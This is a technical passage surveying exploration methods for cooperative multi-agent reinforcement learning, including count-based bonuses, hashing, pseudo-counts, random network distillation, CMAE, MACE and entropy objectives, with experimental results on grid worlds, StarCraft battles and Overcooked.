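Their algorithm, Multi-G-UCB, gives each place a UCB bonus and works out how many agents to send where. The agents travel there and stay until the count of the least-visited place they occupy has doubled. This rule limits the number of moves, which matters because agents lose reward while travelling. The expected regret is of order

γN ln T × ( √(KT) + DK )

where D is the greatest distance between two places and γ limits how fast the crowding weights can grow. The DK term is the cost of travel.

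Over 150,000 steps, Multi-G-UCB had much less regret than agents that each ran a single-agent version. It also did better than variants that waited for the visit count of the median or most-visited place to double. The algorithm plans with the weights f_k, so someone has to know in advance how crowding affects the reward.

A recent theorem shows how much separate counters can waste when actions are equivalent. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, compare ordinary UCB1 with a version in which equivalent actions share a counter but keep their own averages. UCB1 keeps returning to an inferior action until its bonus has shrunk to about the gap Δ, which takes 2 ln T / Δ² tries. If there are m equivalent actions with separate counters, the program pays this cost m times. For large T, the regret is approximately

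- 2 ln T × Σ m_c / Δ_c with separate counters
- 2 ln T × Σ 1 / Δ_c with shared counters

where the sum runs over the inferior groups and m_c is the number of actions in group c. If every inferior group has m actions, separate counters cost m times as much. The same ratio holds in a search tree with fixed rewards at the leaves.

The theorem assumes that the program is given the groups, that all actions in a group have the same reward distribution, and that the best action is unique and alone in its group. Joint actions of interchangeable agents satisfy the first two assumptions. But the best joint action is alone in its group only if every agent takes the same action. With eight agents and three actions each, only three of the 45 groups contain a single joint action. If it is best for three agents to take action 1 and five to take action 2, 56 joint actions are equally good and the theorem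 does not apply.

When it does apply, and all inferior joint actions are equally bad, separate counters lead to about 149 times as much regret for the eight agents in the long run as shared counters. The version with shared counters still begins by trying every joint action once, which takes 6,561 rounds. If the agents really are interchangeable, the team can treat each of the 45 groups as one action with one count and one average. UCB1's original guarantee then applies, however many joint actions the best group contains.

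Sharing can also help when nobody knows the exact groups. The paper mainly applies this to language-model reasoning, where differently worded steps may follow the same strategy. A small network estimates how familiar each step is, and the search uses this estimate instead of an exact count. Changing only the counts at inference raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 percentage points for one model and 2.71 for another.

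### When the structure is unknown or missing

Someone has to supply the coordination graph, or the team has to learn it. Verstraeten and colleagues assume that the graph is known, which is reasonable for a wind farm because engineers know where the turbines are. Choudhury and colleagues connect drones that are close together or have the same destination, and they acknowledge that a graph can be particularly difficult to define when it changes with the state.

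Leaving out an edge can bring back the problems of separate learning. If the graph has no edge between the two agents in the climbing game, each agent averages over its partner's choices, and action 3 looks best to both again. Adding every possible edge reduces this risk but makes it harder to find the best joint action. On a general graph, finding that action is NP-hard, and so is approximating it within a constant factor, according to *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021).

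Some tasks can't be divided among small groups of agents. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) gives the example of a task that requires exactly K agents to be active. A reward that the team gets only in that case can't be written as a sum of rewards for smaller groups, so the graph needs one group containing every agent. Interchangeability can still help, because ten agents that are each active or inactive have 1,024 joint actions, but the number of active agents has only 11 possible values.

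If each agent also has a distinct role, this shortcut no longer works either. When eight agents with three actions each earn a reward for only one joint action, the single group has 6,561 local joint actions, as many as the full table.

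## How can visits to the global state be counted when states rarely repeat?

Splitting a team into small groups reduces the number of joint actions to count. But the team needs a separate set of counts for every global state, and the number of states also grows exponentially with the size of the team. In a room of L × L cells, n agents and a box have L^(2(n+1)) possible arrangements. Adding a third agent to the 15 × 15 box room would raise the number of states from 11.4 million to 2.6 billion, and a table with one four-byte count per state would grow from 46 megabytes to 10 gigabytes.

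The reward depends only on the box's position, which has 225 possible values. With two agents and three million steps, the average visit count is 0.26 per state but about 13,000 per box position.

Full-state counts also reward a lot of pointless movement. While the box is in its starting cell, the agents can stand in 225 × 225 = 50,625 arrangements. The team gets a novelty bonus for each one, although none brings the box closer to the wall.

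In continuous environments, states almost never repeat exactly. If a program recorded positions in the box room to a thousandth of a cell, there would be about 10^25 states. Nearly every state the team reached would be new and earn the same bonus, so the bonus would not guide the agents' exploration.

### Grouping similar states

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, count groups of similar states instead of single ones. Their simplest method, SimHash, turns a state s into a code of k bits:

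φ(s) = sgn(A g(s))

Here g(s) is the state written as a list of D numbers, after any preprocessing, and A is a k × D matrix of random numbers drawn once from a normal distribution. The function sgn keeps only the signs of the k numbers in A g(s), which form the code φ(s). The program counts how often each code occurs and gives the learner a bonus of β / √N(φ(s)), where N(φ(s)) is that count. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula to compress states in COE.

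Each row of A defines a plane through the origin, and the corresponding bit records which side of the plane the state is on. If the angle between two states' vectors is θ, they fall on the same side of a given plane with probability 1 − θ/π, and all k bits match with probability (1 − θ/π)^k.

| Angle between two states | Same 8-bit code | Same 16-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 10° | 0.63 | 0.40 |
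| 45° | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 90° | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

For a team, a change in a decisive component of the state may barely change the angle. For example, two states of the box room might have all coordinates close to 8 and differ only in that the box is one cell further east. The angle between them is about 2.6 degrees, so with probability 0.79 they have the same 16-bit code and the program records no change.

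Longer state vectors make this worse. Suppose a state has 100 entries, each 1 or −1, and one of them shows whether a door is open. Opening the door turns the vector by only 11.5 degrees, which leaves an 8-bit code unchanged with probability 0.59. Opening it again from the same state gives the same code, because A is fixed. Multiplying the door's entry by 10 before hashing increases the angle to about 90 degrees and reduces the probability to 0.004, but the programmer has to know that the door matters.

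Another option is to hash a learned summary of the state. Tang and colleagues trained a neural network to compress Atari screen images, which raised a single learner's score on the game Venture from 263 to 445. In a more recent method for teams, Kontogiannis and colleagues apply SimHash to each agent's estimate of the state, computed from its own observations.

Longer codes separate states better, but each code repeats less often. On the game Frostbite, Tang and colleagues' learner scored 2,869 with no bonus, 3,326 with 16-bit codes, 4,683 with 256-bit codes and only 1,117 with 512-bit codes. The 512-bit codes captured trivial details of the image, so nearly every state counted as new.

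Including the wrong component in a state's code can do as much harm as leaving out the right one. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, Tang and colleagues designed a code by hand from the learner's position, the room number and a few other facts. With this code, the learner averaged 5,661 points. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the average fell to 1,672, because the learner could collect bonuses by watching enemies move at a distance. In a team, teammates' constant movement could distract agents in the same way.

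Tang and colleagues found no significant gain from counting actions as well as states. They suggest that the learner's policy was random enough to try most actions in a new state anyway. A team with thousands of joint actions would not try most of them in a new state.

### The memory cost

Hashing limits the number of states but not the number of joint actions. COE's full table for four foraging agents is 340 megabytes and would grow sixfold with each additional agent.

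Tang and colleagues describe a way to fix the memory in advance, called a count-min sketch. It consists of several arrays of counters. Each item adds 1 to one counter in every array, and the program takes the smallest of those counters as the item's count. Two items that share a counter in one array rarely share one in all of them. After N different items, with l arrays of p counters each, an item that has never occurred gets a positive count with a probability of about

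(1 − e^(−N/p))^l

A run of four million steps can produce up to four million different items. With that many items in six arrays of a million counters each, the probability that a new item appears to have been counted already is 0.90, so the program would treat almost nothing as new. With 15 million counters per array, the probability is 0.00016. The larger arrays take up 360 megabytes in total, slightly more than the full table for four agents, but their size stays the same for larger teams, so the sketch saves memory with five or more agents.

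### Pseudo-counts from a density model

SimHash divides states into fixed groups. A density model can instead give partial credit for similarity. It assigns a probability to every state, based on the states the learner has seen so far. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a pseudo-count from how much that probability rises after one more visit. Let ρ be the state's probability before the visit and ρ′ its probability afterwards. If the state had a count of N̂ out of a total of n̂, these would be

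ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a state has occurred twice in 100 steps, a model that only records frequencies has ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. A model that generalises can also give a positive count to a state it has never seen. If visits to similar states have raised the unseen state's probability to 0.01, and a first visit would raise it to 0.012, the state's pseudo-count is about 5.

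These estimates can be far from the real counts. Bellemare and colleagues tested them on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and reached the far side 1,285 times. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio was also wrong. A smaller β corrects the bonus if all pseudo-counts are too small by the same factor, but no β can correct a wrong ratio, so the learner can be sent to the wrong places.

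The formula also restricts the choice of model. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023), the model must output properly normalised probabilities, raise a state's probability whenever it occurs, and learn from each visit exactly once. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses a neural network called PixelCNN, also requires the learning rate to fall over time. With a constant rate, each visit would raise the probability by a similar amount, and the pseudo-count would stop growing. In an experiment by Lobel and colleagues on a 42 × 42 grid, PixelCNN gave states visited 25 times the same bonus as states visited once.

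Simple density models can overestimate how often a team has visited a joint state. Martin and colleagues treat the features of a state as independent and multiply their frequencies, so the number of counters grows with the number of features instead of the number of states. The box room would need only 90 counters, 15 for each of its six coordinates. But suppose each agent has spent half of 1,000 steps to the left of the box and half to the right, and the two have always been on opposite sides. The model gives "both on the left" a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, so the simplest version of the pseudo-count is 250, even though this has never happened. The bonus for being on the same side would therefore be small, although the agents can only push the box from there.

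### Random networks and coin flips

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty without estimating probabilities. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the states that the learner visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

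b(s) = ‖ f̂(s) − f(s) ‖²

The error tends to be small for familiar states, because the predictor has trained on many similar ones, and larger for new states.

Earlier methods gave a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. In a random environment, a learner could earn these bonuses forever. For example, it could watch static on a television, which no amount of training makes predictable. RND avoids this because its target network always gives the same output for the same state.

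However, the RND bonus has no fixed relation to the number of visits, because how fast it falls depends on how the predictor learns. In Lobel and colleagues' grid, it followed the true counts better than PixelCNN's bonus did, but it varied a lot between states with equal counts and fell faster than 1/√N for frequently visited ones. Inputs also need careful scaling, since the target network can't adapt to them. And if the input is the whole global state, the position of the box may have little effect on the target network's output.

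Burda and colleagues' best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the level, it had to save keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, but it rarely saved them. The researchers concluded that RND can handle the consequences of short-term decisions, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

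Lobel and colleagues' own method, the coin flip network, estimates the count itself. On every visit to a state, the program flips d fair coins and stores the results with the state, each as 1 or −1. A neural network learns to predict the flips from the state. Since the flips are random, its best possible output for each coin is the average of that coin's flips over all visits to the state. After N visits, the expected square of this average is 1/N.

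For example, after three visits the average for one coin is 1 or −1 with probability 1/4, and 1/3 or −1/3 with probability 3/4. The expected square is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3. Using several coins reduces the noise, and the square root of the mean square gives the usual bonus of 1/√N.

This works with any type of network and any training procedure. However, the network may output values near zero for a state unlike any it has trained on, which would wrongly give that state a very high count. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a count of about 1.

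The coin flip network predicted the true counts on the grid accurately, but that didn't always improve exploration. The learner performed about as well with RND when its moves had predictable results, and the coin flip network gained an advantage as the results became more random. The coin flip network also beat RND on six of nine tasks with a simulated robot arm and tied on one. Researchers have since used the estimator outside games and robotics. For example, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses it to train language models on preferences.

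The coin flip network requires storing past states and their flips, but not a table of joint actions. Lobel and colleagues left counting actions for future work. A version that takes the state and the earlier agents' choices as input could in principle supply COE's conditional counts without a table.

### Counting a few components at a time

Most of the full state may be irrelevant, however well its visit counts are estimated. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduces cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE), which counts only a few components of the state at a time.

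A projection keeps some components of the state and drops the rest. In the box room, the projection onto the box's two coordinates has 225 values. CMAE keeps a table of counts for each projection under consideration and updates all the tables after every step. A state with M components has 2^M projections, usually too many to track, so CMAE starts with single components. At regular intervals, it extends the current projection by one component in every possible way.

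CMAE chooses which projection to explore by how unevenly the team has visited its values. If p(v) is the share of visits with value v, the normalised entropy is

η = − Σ p(v) ln p(v) / ln m

where m is the number of different values that have occurred so far. It is 1 if all of these are equally common and close to 0 if one dominates. Suppose the box has spent 98% of the time in its starting column and 1% in each of the two columns beside it. Its column then has η = 0.10. The column of an agent that has spent equal time in all 15 columns has η = 1. CMAE draws a projection at random with probability proportional to e^(−η), which favours the box.

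The preference is mild because η lies between 0 and 1, so no projection can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as another. If the box's two coordinates each have η = 0.10 and the agents' four coordinates each have η = 1, CMAE picks one of the box's coordinates 55% of the time.

The formula can also overstate exploration, because values that have never occurred don't count towards m. If the box has spent half its time in each of two columns, η is 1, as if the team had explored all 15. CMAE also ignores components that have never changed. If the box always starts in the same cell, the agents must push it by accident before CMAE can choose to explore its position.

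After choosing a projection, CMAE samples a batch of past states from the stored experience and sets the one whose projected value has the lowest count as the shared goal. If the projection keeps only the box's position, the goal is a state with the box in a rarely visited position. CMAE then adds a reward to the stored experience wherever the team reached the goal, and each agent's exploration policy learns from this reward to reach it. In one-step games, sharing a goal keeps agents from repeating combinations, and here it also gives them a reason to push the box in the same direction. The goal is always a state the team has reached before, so the agents still have to go beyond it to discover new states.

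Each agent also has a target policy, which learns only from the task's reward and not from the reward for reaching goals. The target policies therefore can't remain too optimistic after training, whereas the values in COE can. During training, the agents' actions come from a mixture of the exploration and target policies, and the share of the exploration policies falls to zero over time.

In continuous environments, CMAE gives each projection its own hash function. SimHash would be a poor choice for a single component, because its bits would depend only on the component's sign. Dividing the component's range into intervals would work better.

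### How well CMAE works

The first tests of CMAE used three grid tasks, each with two agents and a reward only for completing the task. One is the box room. In another, Pass, the agents must move to another room through a door that is open only while an agent stands on a switch. The third, Secret Room, has three doors, and both agents must get into the right one of three small rooms.

CMAE solved all three tasks within three million steps in all five runs. Q-learning scored zero on all of them, with or without a count bonus. The two methods from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, which reward agents for influencing each other, also scored zero in that time. They eventually reached 80% success, but needed 160 to 448 million steps, compared with about 2.3 to 2.4 million for CMAE. Part of the difference is that the influence-based methods collect a lot of experience between updates.

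With extra rewards along the way, CMAE had no advantage in the box room. It averaged 1.38 there, compared with 1.58 for plain Q-learning.

The StarCraft tests used three battles in which the team received a reward only for eliminating all enemies. CMAE trained its policies with QMIX. The table shows the percentage of battles won, with standard deviations over five runs. Weighted QMIX is a variant that gives some joint actions more weight in training.

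| Battle | CMAE | QMIX with count bonus | Weighted QMIX with count bonus | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (three marines against three) | 47.7 ± 35.1 | 11.7 ± 16.9 | 11.5 ± 8.6 | 0 |
| 2m_vs_1z (two marines against one zealot) | 44.3 ± 20.8 | 19.8 ± 14.1 | 19.4 ± 18.1 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z (three stalkers against five zealots) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CMAE's results varied greatly between runs. On 3m, its 36-point lead over QMIX with a count bonus is only about twice the standard error, so the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. The grid results are much clearer.

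Removing parts of CMAE lowered its win rate in the 3m battle. The rate fell from 47.7% to 25.4% when the agents used the same policies for exploring and for the task. It fell to 9.4%, no better than QMIX with an ordinary count bonus, when CMAE chose goals by counting full states instead of projections. Shared goals therefore seem to help little in this battle if the team chooses them from the full state space.

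No method won a single game on the sparse version of 3s_vs_5z. COE's 97% win rate on this battle came from a version with frequent rewards. To win, the stalkers have to scatter the zealots and fight them one at a time, and the experimenters think no method is likely to discover this strategy without intermediate rewards.

CMAE's limit on the size of projections may also have played a part. By the paper's description, a StarCraft state has five components per unit, or 30 in 3m, which makes over a billion projections. The experiments used only the 4,525 with at most three components. The reward depends on the health of three enemies in 3m and one in 2m_vs_1z, which fits into one such projection. In 3s_vs_5z, it depends on the health of five, so no projection that CMAE could use contained everything that determines the reward.

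CMAE assumes that the reward depends on only a few components of the state. This is true of the box room, but not of a task where each agent has to take its own place in a large formation. It also assumes that the components most worth exploring are those whose values have been visited least evenly. The team would therefore explore the positions of a heavy object unrelated to the reward just as much as those of the box.

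### Later ways to choose what matters

Later methods still focus on components that rarely change, but don't always count visits. In *Multi-agent Exploration with Sub-state Entropy Estimation*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that CMAE's counts don't handle continuous spaces well. They instead estimate how varied a group of components is from the distances between nearby data points. Their method starts with the least varied component, adds others one at a time, and uses RND to measure novelty within the chosen group. They report that the method makes a standard algorithm learn considerably faster on several StarCraft battles. Distances depend on units, though, so measuring health from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 would make it look more varied.

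Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by dividing each component by its average change. Instead of choosing a few components, they give all of them weights, with the highest weights for those whose changes vary least. Their method, FIM, adds this intrinsic reward at every step:

r = Σ w_d × I_d × max(e_d, 1)

The sum runs over the components d, and w_d is the weight. I_d measures how much more the component changes under the team's joint action than it would if one agent at a time acted randomly. e_d is a running total of the team's earlier influence on that component, in which older influence counts less, so a second push on the same box is worth more than a first push on another.

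Park and colleagues tested this in a room with two boxes, where the agents must work together to push either box to a wall. FIM was the only method that solved the task, and it failed when either the weights or the fading total was removed. Another method rewarded agents for influencing the boxes, which its designers had specified as important, but it also failed. The agents therefore needed to keep working on the same component, in addition to knowing which components mattered.

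Agents trained with FIM also learned to win the sparse-reward version of 3s_vs_5z, where plain QMIX failed again. FIM gave high weights to the enemies' health, and the agents learned to lure enemies into view and attack them one at a time. The comparison with CMAE's zero is indirect, because Park and colleagues did not run CMAE and their version of the battle subtracts a point for a loss. FIM's result still shows that agents can discover the necessary strategy without intermediate rewards.

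*MESA* (2024) uses related training tasks to learn where to explore. It first collects the combinations of states and joint actions that earned high rewards in those tasks, assuming that they occupy a small part of the whole space. It then trains several exploration policies to cover that part and uses them on new tasks. The training tasks must resemble the new one, and the team must already be able to find the reward in them.

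## Should novelty be judged for the whole team or for each agent?

Even with a way to estimate visit counts, designers must decide whose visits to count. Suppose two agents are searching a building. If one has been in the kitchen fifty times and the other has never entered it, the kitchen is new only to the second agent. Even if both know every room, one may never have been in the kitchen while the other was in the cellar, so that combination would be new to the team. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed this mismatch between local (individual) and global (team) novelty as an open question.

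Keeping a separate record for each agent takes the fewest resources, but it fails in the heavy box room. Each agent can visit all 225 cells, until none is novel to it, without the two agents ever standing on the same side of the box at once.

Counting the team's joint states would reward agents for useful new combinations of positions, but also for a lot of pointless movement. If the task is to collect treasures from different rooms, one agent's location doesn't matter when the other finds a treasure, yet the team earns a bonus for every new combination of locations.

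A compromise is to treat a place as familiar once any agent has been there. This keeps the agents from searching the same room twice, but it also removes their incentive to follow each other. If all the agents must reach the same goal, the first to explore the goal's room uses up the bonus that would have drawn the others there.

### Combining the agents' records

*Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) introduces and compares several such compromises. Each agent i has its own novelty function fᵢ = 1 / N^0.7, where N is the number of times it has visited a cell. This falls faster than the usual 1/√N, reaching 0.04 instead of 0.1 after 100 visits. When agent i enters a cell, the program combines that cell's novelty values for all agents into one reward, gᵢ.

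Iqbal and Sha want this reward to meet two conditions:

- If a cell becomes less novel to any agent, the reward for visiting it should not rise. Formally, ∂gᵢ / ∂fⱼ ≥ 0 for all i and j.
- If a cell's novelty to agent i approaches zero, so should agent i's reward. Otherwise, an agent might keep returning to a place it knows well just because its teammates have never seen it.

They propose five types of reward. The table shows how each applies to a cell that agent A has visited ten times and agent B twice. The cell's novelty is 0.20 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.41 on average.

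| Type | Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The agent's own novelty | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Minimum | The lowest novelty for any agent | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Covering | Rewards cells more novel to the agent than average | No reward | Reward |
| Burrowing | Rewards cells less novel to the agent than average | Reward | No reward |
| Leader-follower | Burrowing for the first agent (here A), covering for the rest | Reward | Reward |

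Burrowing leads agents to explore new cells even though it sends them to places they already know. An agent that keeps moving deeper into its own region finds cells that its teammates have not seen. These cells soon become less novel to that agent than to its teammates, so it continues until it reaches a dead end, much like a depth-first search.

Covering does not strictly meet the condition on lost novelty. If two agents, A and B, have visited a cell equally often, neither earns a covering reward there. One more visit by A lowers the average novelty, so B starts to earn a reward.

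Since nobody knows in advance which reward type suits a task, Iqbal and Sha train one set of policies for each type. All the sets learn from the same stored experience, whichever set collected it. At the start of each episode, a controller picks a set with probability proportional to e^φ, where φ is the set's learned score. Training raises the scores of the sets that earn the most task reward, and an entropy term keeps the controller from favoring one set too strongly too early.

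The main tests used a grid where agents start in a central room and look for treasures. The environment replaces one action in ten with a random one, and holes that open at random send agents back to the start. The table shows the average number of treasures found per episode, with standard deviations over six runs. When all agents must collect the same treasure, it counts once for each agent that reaches it.

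| Task | Agents | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the treasures | 2 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 1.62 ± 0.59 | 0.13 ± 0.12 | 1.98 ± 0.06 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
| Divide the treasures | 3 | 1.16 ± 0.11 | 1.49 ± 0.76 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.06 ± 1.05 | 0.34 ± 0.45 | 2.23 ± 0.73 |
| Meet at one treasure | 2 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.10 | 1.11 ± 0.99 | 0.98 ± 0.05 | 1.73 ± 0.66 | 1.83 ± 0.41 |
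| Meet at one treasure | 3 | 2.66 ± 0.80 | 1.11 ± 0.29 | 0.54 ± 0.80 | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 3.00 ± 0.00 | 1.80 ± 0.71 |
| Each collects its own | 2 | 1.39 ± 0.94 | 0.67 ± 1.03 | 0.29 ± 0.37 | 0.67 ± 1.03 | 0.83 ± 0.67 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |

When two agents had to divide the treasures, they found nearly all of them with burrowing rewards and almost none with independent rewards. Iqbal and Sha attribute this to the need to spread out, but duplicated effort can't fully explain it. Two agents that search the same places should still find one of the two treasures, yet agents with independent rewards found 0.14 on average, so they usually found neither. Burrowing's persistence probably matters too, since holes open more often in this task than in the other two. In a version built in the first-person game VizDoom, agents found 0.94 treasures with independent rewards and 1.94 with burrowing, which fits Iqbal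 and Sha's explanation much better.

The minimum reward shows a drawback of sharing novelty. It scored 0.92 when two agents had to meet at one treasure, as expected if one agent gets there and the other has no reason to follow. Leader-follower rewards scored highest with three agents, but only slightly above independent rewards, and they scored below independent rewards with two agents.

The controller matched or beat the best single reward when the agents divided the treasures. It also came first when two agents each had their own treasure, even though that task needs no coordination. In the two runs that Iqbal and Sha examined, it settled on burrowing just as the agents learned the task. Burrowing on its own can permanently commit an agent to the wrong region, while the controller can delay burrowing until each agent's region happens to contain its treasure. But trying every reward type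 takes time, and the controller scored only 1.80 on the task where three agents meet at one treasure.

Iqbal and Sha also tried a joint count, which records how often the agents have occupied each combination of positions. Agents trained with it learned more slowly than those trained with the controller on all three two-agent tasks. A joint count makes the team search every combination thoroughly, but in these tasks the agents mostly need to reach the right places, and few combinations matter.

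### When the combination matters

Joint novelty has a better case where the reward depends on where all the agents are at once. Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give every agent the same reward for the novelty of the joint observation, which is simply all the local observations put together:

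r = max[ RND(o′) − α RND(o), 0 ] × √(2b(o′))

Here o and o′ are the joint observations before and after a step, RND is the prediction error of random network distillation, and α is a scaling factor. The first part rewards moves from familiar to less familiar situations. The second part, b, is large when o′ differs from what the team has seen earlier in the same episode. Neither part needs observations to repeat exactly, so the method, called JIM, also works in continuous environments.

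Toquebiau and colleagues see relative overgeneralisation as partly an exploration problem. They built an environment where agents can earn a high reward only by coordinating precisely, or a lower reward more easily. QMIX performed poorly there, and adding JIM's reward helped. They argue that agents that explore joint actions evenly will choose the best combination more often and learn from it. This is plausible, but the climbing game showed that exploring evenly does not fully solve the problem.

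### Sharing one number

JIM's training program needs access to every agent's observations. *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) studies agents that train separately and can't see the global state. At every time step in the paper's method, MACE, each agent sends its teammates a single number that measures the novelty of its own observation. Every agent then uses the sum of all these numbers as a reward.

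In the grid tasks, an agent's novelty is 10/√N, where N is the number of times it has visited its current cell. If agent 1 is in a cell it has visited 100 times and agent 2 is in a cell for the first time, both receive the sum of their novelties, 1 + 10 = 11. With separate rewards, agent 1 would receive only 1 and would have little reason to help keep the team in this new situation.

Jiang and colleagues admit that the sum can miss new combinations of positions. Suppose each agent is in a cell it has visited 100 times, but the two have never been in those cells at the same time. The combination is new, but the sum is only 2. The agents in the box room could have this problem when they first line up on the same side of the box. No way of adding up local novelties can fix it, because they don't record which positions occurred together. Using the largest number instead of the sum has the same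 flaw, and it did worse in a test.

MACE also rewards an agent for actions that lead to discoveries by its teammates. For each teammate j, this reward is

zⱼ × ln( p(a | o, zⱼ) / π(a | o) )

where zⱼ is the teammate's total novelty from this step to the end of the episode, with later novelty discounted. π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it observes o, and p(a | o, zⱼ) is the probability that it had taken a, given how much novelty the teammate went on to find. The program can compute this only in hindsight, once the episode is over.

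For example, suppose an agent near a door switch steps towards it with probability 0.25. In episodes where its teammate later found a lot of novelty, with z = 40, the agent had taken that step 75% of the time. The reward for the step is 40 × ln(0.75/0.25), or about 44, before scaling. If the step had been equally common in all episodes, the logarithm would be zero and the agent would get no reward for the novelty its teammate found. Versions of MACE that used only z or only the logarithm did worse than the version that used both.

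Two of the three grid tasks are versions of Pass and Secret Room, where one agent has to hold a door open for the other. The third and hardest requires three agents to use four switches in the right order. Agents rewarded only for their own novelty solved none of the tasks. Agents rewarded for summed novelty did better, and MACE, with both summed novelty and a hindsight reward, did best on all three. When Jiang and colleagues mapped the rewards in the one-door task, the hindsight reward peaked around the switch, while the summed novelty was spread more loosely over the lower part of the room.

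MACE also did best in three versions of Overcooked, a cooking game in which two agents pass ingredients and dishes across a counter. Here the sum mattered more than the hindsight reward, because summed novelty alone beat local novelty combined with the hindsight reward in every version.

In StarCraft battles with sparse rewards, the value of sharing novelty depended on the task. With three marines on each side, agents that used only their own novelty learned to win every battle in three of eight runs. With two marines against one zealot, they learned nothing. The marines win that battle by taking turns, with one running away while the other shoots. In the three-marine battle, an agent's behaviour hardly affects whether its teammates can fire, so separate exploration sometimes succeeds. MACE learned faster or won more often than versions of it with parts removed, both in these two battles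 and in a third with eight marines on each side.

Jiang and colleagues also compared MACE with two centrally trained methods. MASER, which picks goals from stored observations, failed on all three grid tasks and won less often than MACE in the two-marine battle. They ran MASER with its default settings, which seem tailored to StarCraft, so its failure on the grids may be weak evidence against the method. CMAE needs fewer samples than MACE on the two shared grid tasks, according to its published results. But CMAE has access to the global state, learns its values in a table and can reuse old experience, so MACE's advantage is that it works with much less information.

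The main practical difficulty is choosing the weight of the hindsight reward. On the grids, a weight ten times higher or lower than the best one did significantly worse, and the weights chosen for the three StarCraft battles ranged from 0.005 to 1. Every agent must also be able to send its number to every other agent during training.

### Three kinds of entropy

These experiments compare particular rewards on particular tasks. Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025), in *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, ask more generally what a team should try to cover when it doesn't yet know its task. They measure coverage by entropy, as CMAE does, but without normalising it: H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of time spent in a state. There are three versions:

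- Joint entropy uses the combined state of all agents.
- Separate (or "disjoint") entropy uses each agent's own state, with one value per agent.
- Mixture entropy first averages the agents' distributions over places and then takes the entropy of that average. It requires all agents to have the same set of possible states.

Consider two agents in a corridor of four cells. The table shows the long-run entropies for three ways of covering it.

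| Behaviour | Joint | Separate, per agent | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cover all four cells, always together | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Both cover all four cells independently | 2.77 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| One covers the left half, the other the right half | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

Zamboni and colleagues prove that for n agents the three are linked by

H(joint) / n ≤ average H(separate) ≤ H(mixture) ≤ highest H(separate) + ln n ≤ H(joint) + ln n

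So mixture entropy can exceed joint entropy by at most ln n, which is 0.69 for two agents and 2.08 for eight. A team that raises its mixture entropy far enough must also raise its joint entropy. The chain also shows why separate entropy can be misleading. In the last row of the table, the agents together cover the whole corridor, but each agent's own entropy is only half its maximum.

Zamboni and colleagues favour the mixture because it lets agents divide the space between them. In the long run, however, agents don't need to divide the space to get the same mixture entropy, as all three behaviours in the table show. Dividing it makes a difference when time is short. In a two-step episode, agents that split the corridor can cover all four cells, while agents that stay together cover only two.

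### Why joint entropy suffers with few episodes

Short episodes hurt the joint objective most. On a 10 × 10 grid, two agents in a single 50-step episode can reach a joint entropy of at most ln 50 = 3.91, which they do by never repeating a joint state. They can manage this without leaving a 5 × 5 corner, which has 625 combinations of positions, but their mixture entropy there cannot exceed ln 25 = 3.22. To reach the maximum mixture entropy of ln 100 = 4.61, they would have to visit each of the 100 cells exactly once between them.

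A theorem makes a related point about policies that agents optimise for the long run and then use for only K episodes. With high probability, the gap between the long-run score and the average score over K episodes is at most

L T √( 2M ln(2T/δ) / K )

where T is the length of an episode, δ is the allowed probability of error, and L limits how sharply the score can change with the distribution. M is the number of joint states for the joint objective, the number of states of one agent for the separate objective, and that same number divided by n for the mixture. In the 10 × 10 grid with two agents, M is 10,000, 100 and 50. The joint bound is therefore 10 times the separate one and 14 times the mixture one. With four agents, it is 2,000 times the mixture one.

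The bounds are informative only in how they scale. With L = 1, one episode of 50 steps and δ = 0.05, even the mixture bound is about 1,400, while the entropy can't exceed 4.61. The mixture's advantage from having more agents also depends on treating their positions as separate samples, but teammates who always walk together add almost no information.

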